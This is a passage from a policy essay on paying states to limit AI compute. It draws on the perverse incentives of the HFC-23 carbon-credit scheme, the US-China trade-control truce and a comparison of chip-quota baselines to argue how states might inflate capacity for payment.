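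The campaign group CDM Watch tested the limits against the factories' own figures in 163 monitoring reports from projects that had received credits. Its results, in Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), show that the waste rate at 11 projects stayed at or just above the highest level that earned credits, although in most factories it had varied much more before the scheme. One Chinese factory made 15 to 20 tons of refrigerant a day until it reached its yearly limit, then cut back or shut down until the first day of the next crediting year.

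The strongest evidence came from two factories, one in China and one in Mexico, that kept producing after they had used up their credits for the year. Both made much less waste when it earned them nothing. The Chinese factory's waste averaged 1.1 per cent over five months, compared with 1.6 to 1.9 per cent before the scheme began. Two factories are a small sample, but they show that managers could reduce waste when they had no reason to produce it.

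The CDM Methodologies Panel, the United Nations panel responsible for the rules, was more cautious. Its *Note on AM0001* pointed out that waste rates also vary with a factory's workload and the age of its catalyst, and that waste uses up fluorine, which the factory has to buy. But it counted twelve factories that stopped production when they reached their limit, and it warned that the credits gave owners a strong reason to keep old factories open.

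The scheme's executive board suspended the crediting rules in 2010, according to Carbon Market Watch (2011). The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Approaches for AM0001* then considered a maximum waste rate of 1 per cent, or perhaps 1.2 per cent for factories that also burned waste from production lines outside the scheme. Munnings and colleagues report that the next version of the rules used 1 per cent. New Zealand barred its companies from using HFC-23 credits from December 2012, and the European Union did the same after April 2013.

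### How much the perverse incentives cost

Russian factories did worse under a related scheme, Joint Implementation, which left most approvals to the host country. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss compared the factories' waste before and after they could earn credits for producing more of it. At one plant in Perm, waste of another greenhouse gas, sulphur hexafluoride, rose from 2 to 16.9 per cent of useful output, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Schneider estimated that the Russian plants received 28 to 33 million excess credits.

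Yeo (2015), in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*, puts the total for the four plants in the study at 54 million credits, so more than half may have been excess. Three of the plants once had safeguards against inflated waste but later lost them, and the fourth never had any. The contrast with China and Mexico suggests that even imperfect limits prevented a lot of abuse.

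Munnings and colleagues go further and argue that the Chinese and Mexican projects probably did no net harm. They compared the credits that 12 factories received from 2006 to 2013 with three projections of what the factories would have emitted without the scheme. In the middle projection, the factories received credit for 5,926 tons of HFC-23 that they would not otherwise have produced, about 14 per cent of the total. But they also destroyed 5,941 tons without credit, because their baselines stayed fixed while their business would have grown.

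This result depends heavily on the projection, which for the middle case came from one expert's view of how fast a factory might grow. Other combinations of assumptions about growth and perverse incentives gave results from 147 million tons of extra carbon dioxide equivalent to a saving of 555 million tons. The finding is also consistent with cheating by the factories, because strict rules elsewhere in the scheme may have made up for it.

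A payer could not count on the same luck with compute. A fixed baseline would soon fall below what a fast-growing state would have built, so the payer would get some restraint for free. The factories accepted making some cuts without payment because burning waste gas cost them almost nothing. A state giving up valuable chips would be more likely to demand a higher price or leave the agreement.

Munnings and colleagues reject the common criticism that the scheme encouraged companies to build new factories just to earn credits, because only factories with at least three years of operation in 2000–2004 could take part. But this rule also meant that newer factories were not paid to stop venting their waste.

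### Why a payer might buy off capacity it knows is artificial

Better information about baselines might not solve the problem. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Calel, 2011) describes a game in which a company first decides whether to build a polluting plant, and the scheme's board then decides whether to give the company credits for cleaning up. The board knows that the plant would lose money without the credits.

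The board would like to announce that such plants will get nothing. But once the plant exists, it will pollute freely unless the board pays to stop most of the pollution. The board therefore pays, and because the company can predict this, it builds the plant.

In the chip example, suppose a state has built 100,000 chips above its quota purely to be paid to switch them off, and the payer thinks that leaving them running would do $5 billion of harm a year. Paying $1 billion a year to have them switched off looks like a bargain, whatever the state's motive. Calel's conditions also fit compute fairly well. This tactic works best when the builder suffers little of the harm and the remedy is cheap and effective, and a state can switch chips off quickly. But the state may suffer much of the harm itself if the danger is an AI system that nobody controls.

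Calel argues that playing the game repeatedly would not help, since each new company does best by building and the board then does best by paying. This seems too pessimistic, because a payer that expects many more demands could refuse the first few, accept the harm, and save money later if other states believed it would keep refusing. But building that reputation can mean accepting a lot of harm. The United States turned down North Korea's demand for $1 billion a year to stop missile exports, and the exports continued.

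### Trade controls exchanged in October 2025

On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on the list. On 9 October China greatly widened its controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month, each government suspended for a year the measure it had announced only weeks earlier, according to a Chinese statement that the law firm Pillsbury quotes. Treasury Secretary Bessent described the American suspension as "in return for" the Chinese one, in an interview that Kharon reports.

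The timing suggests that China created its rare earth restrictions partly to trade them away. CSIS's *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (2025) noted that they would strengthen Beijing's position in the coming talks, and the Egmont Institute, a Belgian think tank, gave negotiating leverage as the first of two explanations. The American rule also came shortly before the meeting, but it had an obvious practical use, because a blacklisted company could otherwise buy through a subsidiary.

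The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *China's New Rare-Earth Controls Send Shockwaves Through Global Supply Chains* instead describes the controls as one of a series of tit-for-tat measures that followed trade talks in Madrid that September. Both explanations can be true, since governments often retaliate to get the other side to withdraw its measure.

The exchange was also part of a larger deal, so it is hard to tell what each side gained from each control. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists an American tariff cut of 10 percentage points and a Chinese promise to buy at least 25 million tons of soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028. China also agreed to ease controls on critical minerals dating back to 2023. In *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength*, Burnham (2025) argues that fear of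 trade disruption later led Washington to approve the sale of better chips to China. If so, Beijing gained more from its controls than the suspension of one American rule.

Both governments have extended the suspension of their measures to 10 January 2027 rather than abolishing them, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A Chinese scholar quoted in The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) said that Beijing keeps a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington tightens its chip rules again. A government can therefore trade a suspended control more than once.

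*What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) points out that Washington announced its latest chip rule only days before Trump met Xi in November 2026. A week before that announcement, Chinese experts had urged the United States to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage, according to *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Each country can plausibly accuse the other of using new restrictions this way.

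The truce is only a loose precedent for a paid quota, because the two sides mainly exchanged restrictions. But it suggests that governments are likely to create leverage that costs them little. Writing an export control costs a government very little, whereas buying 100,000 chips at $30,000 each costs $3 billion. A state looking for something to trade would probably begin with a cheap announcement, such as a plan for a giant data centre.

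### Baselines that are harder to inflate

The next table applies several baselines to an invented state with 30 million people. Without an agreement, it would have reached 150,000 chips, so a fair payment at the original rate is $0.5 billion a year. It had 60,000 chips two years before talks began and 120,000 when they began. During the talks it hurried to reach 200,000, and it announced a plan for 300,000.

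| Baseline | Chips counted | Payment a year | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced plan | 300,000 | $2 billion | The payer |
| Chips when the agreement is signed | 200,000 | $1 billion | The payer |
| Chips when talks began | 120,000 | $0.2 billion | States with real construction under way |
| Chips on a fixed past date | 60,000 | Nothing | States that started late |
| Equal share per person | 74,000 | Nothing | States that already have many chips |
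| None; a flat fee for verified conduct | Not needed | As agreed | States with large real plans |

A baseline set at a past date is hard to manipulate if nobody knew at the time that the date would matter. But officials announced the HFC-23 scheme in 2003 and based its limits on figures up to the end of 2004. Munnings and colleagues cite evidence that factories raised their emissions before the baseline period ended. Their simplest remedy is to announce nothing until it is too late to change the figures. Governments could hardly negotiate a compute quota in secret, so they would have to choose a baseline date from before talks became likely. This would favour the countries that bought chips first, and poor countries would have good reason to object.

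Equal shares per person would treat poor countries better, and no government can quickly increase its population. The world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips come to about 2.5 for every 1,000 people. The United States would be entitled to roughly 850,000, but CSIS estimated that it would have 14.3 million by the end of 2025, so it would have to shut down most of its chips or buy other countries' shares. North Korea would be entitled to about 64,000. If the payer bought all of these at $10,000 each a year, North Korea would receive $640 million a year for chips it had little chance of obtaining. That is at least seven times what the fuel oil supplied under the Agreed Framework cost in most years.

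Refusing to pay for capacity built after talks begin would remove the reward for hurried construction, if the payer kept its word. In the example, the state would have to switch off 100,000 chips for $0.2 billion a year. It might accept if it had bought the extra chips only to be paid, because it would have no better use for them. A state with paying customers would refuse, because it would lose about $0.9 billion a year at the earlier figure of $9,000 a chip. The rule would therefore work best against states that were building for the payment, but it might also start a rush to build at the first rumour of talks.

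Paying for verified conduct removes the need for a baseline. The payer could offer a fixed sum to a state that moved its chips into declared data centres, admitted inspectors and stayed under the ceiling, regardless of how many chips the state said it might have bought. Calel and Munnings and colleagues similarly suggest funding the equipment that destroys HFC-23 directly. For a factory like the one in the first table, that would mean a single payment of about $13.6 million instead of up to $35 million a year.

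Direct funding would work less well for compute, because a state that gives up chips also loses what they would have earned. A fee that covered only the cost of inspections would attract states that had no plans to build and put off those with ambitious plans. The payer could add a fixed sum for each state based on its income and electricity supply, which are hard to change quickly, but it would overpay some states and fail to attract others. The fee should also cover inspection visits, to avoid another Kumchang-ri.

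No baseline suits every country. For states that already have many chips, the best baseline is probably the number of chips they held on a past date, combined with a flat fee for verified conduct. A state with very few chips would need a growth allowance, or it would have little reason to join.

### Which states could demand payment

The largest builders would build even if nobody offered to pay them to stop. American technology companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly because they expect customers to pay for the computing. At $10,000 per chip per year, paying the United States to give up half of its estimated 14.3 million chips would cost more than $70 billion a year, and no other country is likely to offer that. More plausibly, the United States and China would each accept limits if the other did too. The baseline problem would remain, because each could still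 exaggerate its plans to get a higher quota.

A payer that controls the supply of chips can also manipulate the baseline, by lowering it. The Straits Times cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from renting data centres abroad, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. If the United States stopped both before the two sides settled a baseline, it could claim that China was giving up much less.

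Most small states would have trouble making a credible threat to build. They cannot make advanced chips, and a supplier can check whether they have ordered any. Under the November rule, chip exports to five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, already need an American licence. If one of them announced a plan for 300,000 chips and asked the United States for compensation, the United States could refuse the licence. This power would weaken if Chinese factories began to export large numbers of comparable chips.

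In 1994 North Korea could run its small reactor on its own natural uranium, so the United States could not stop plutonium production by withholding a part. A poor state with a few thousand chips is much less independent because it has no similar capacity to make more chips. It could charge for inspections or hint that it has hidden chips, but it would struggle to threaten a rapid expansion.

The states best placed to build computing capacity in order to be paid for limiting it are those with money, electricity and permission to import chips, but too few customers to keep all the chips in use. The United Arab Emirates has the first three, and its 2025 deal with the United States covered 500,000 chips a year. In the example, one year's supply would put it 400,000 chips above the quota and entitle it to $4 billion a year. It expects to earn money from the chips, so there is no reason to think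 it wants them as leverage. But a payment scheme could give a country in its position a reason to buy more chips than it could use. Such a country would be near the profitable middle of Volpe's curve.

The United States could limit this problem by settling the quota before it approves the chip exports. Once the chips arrive, it would have to pay for them, threaten the owner or let them run.
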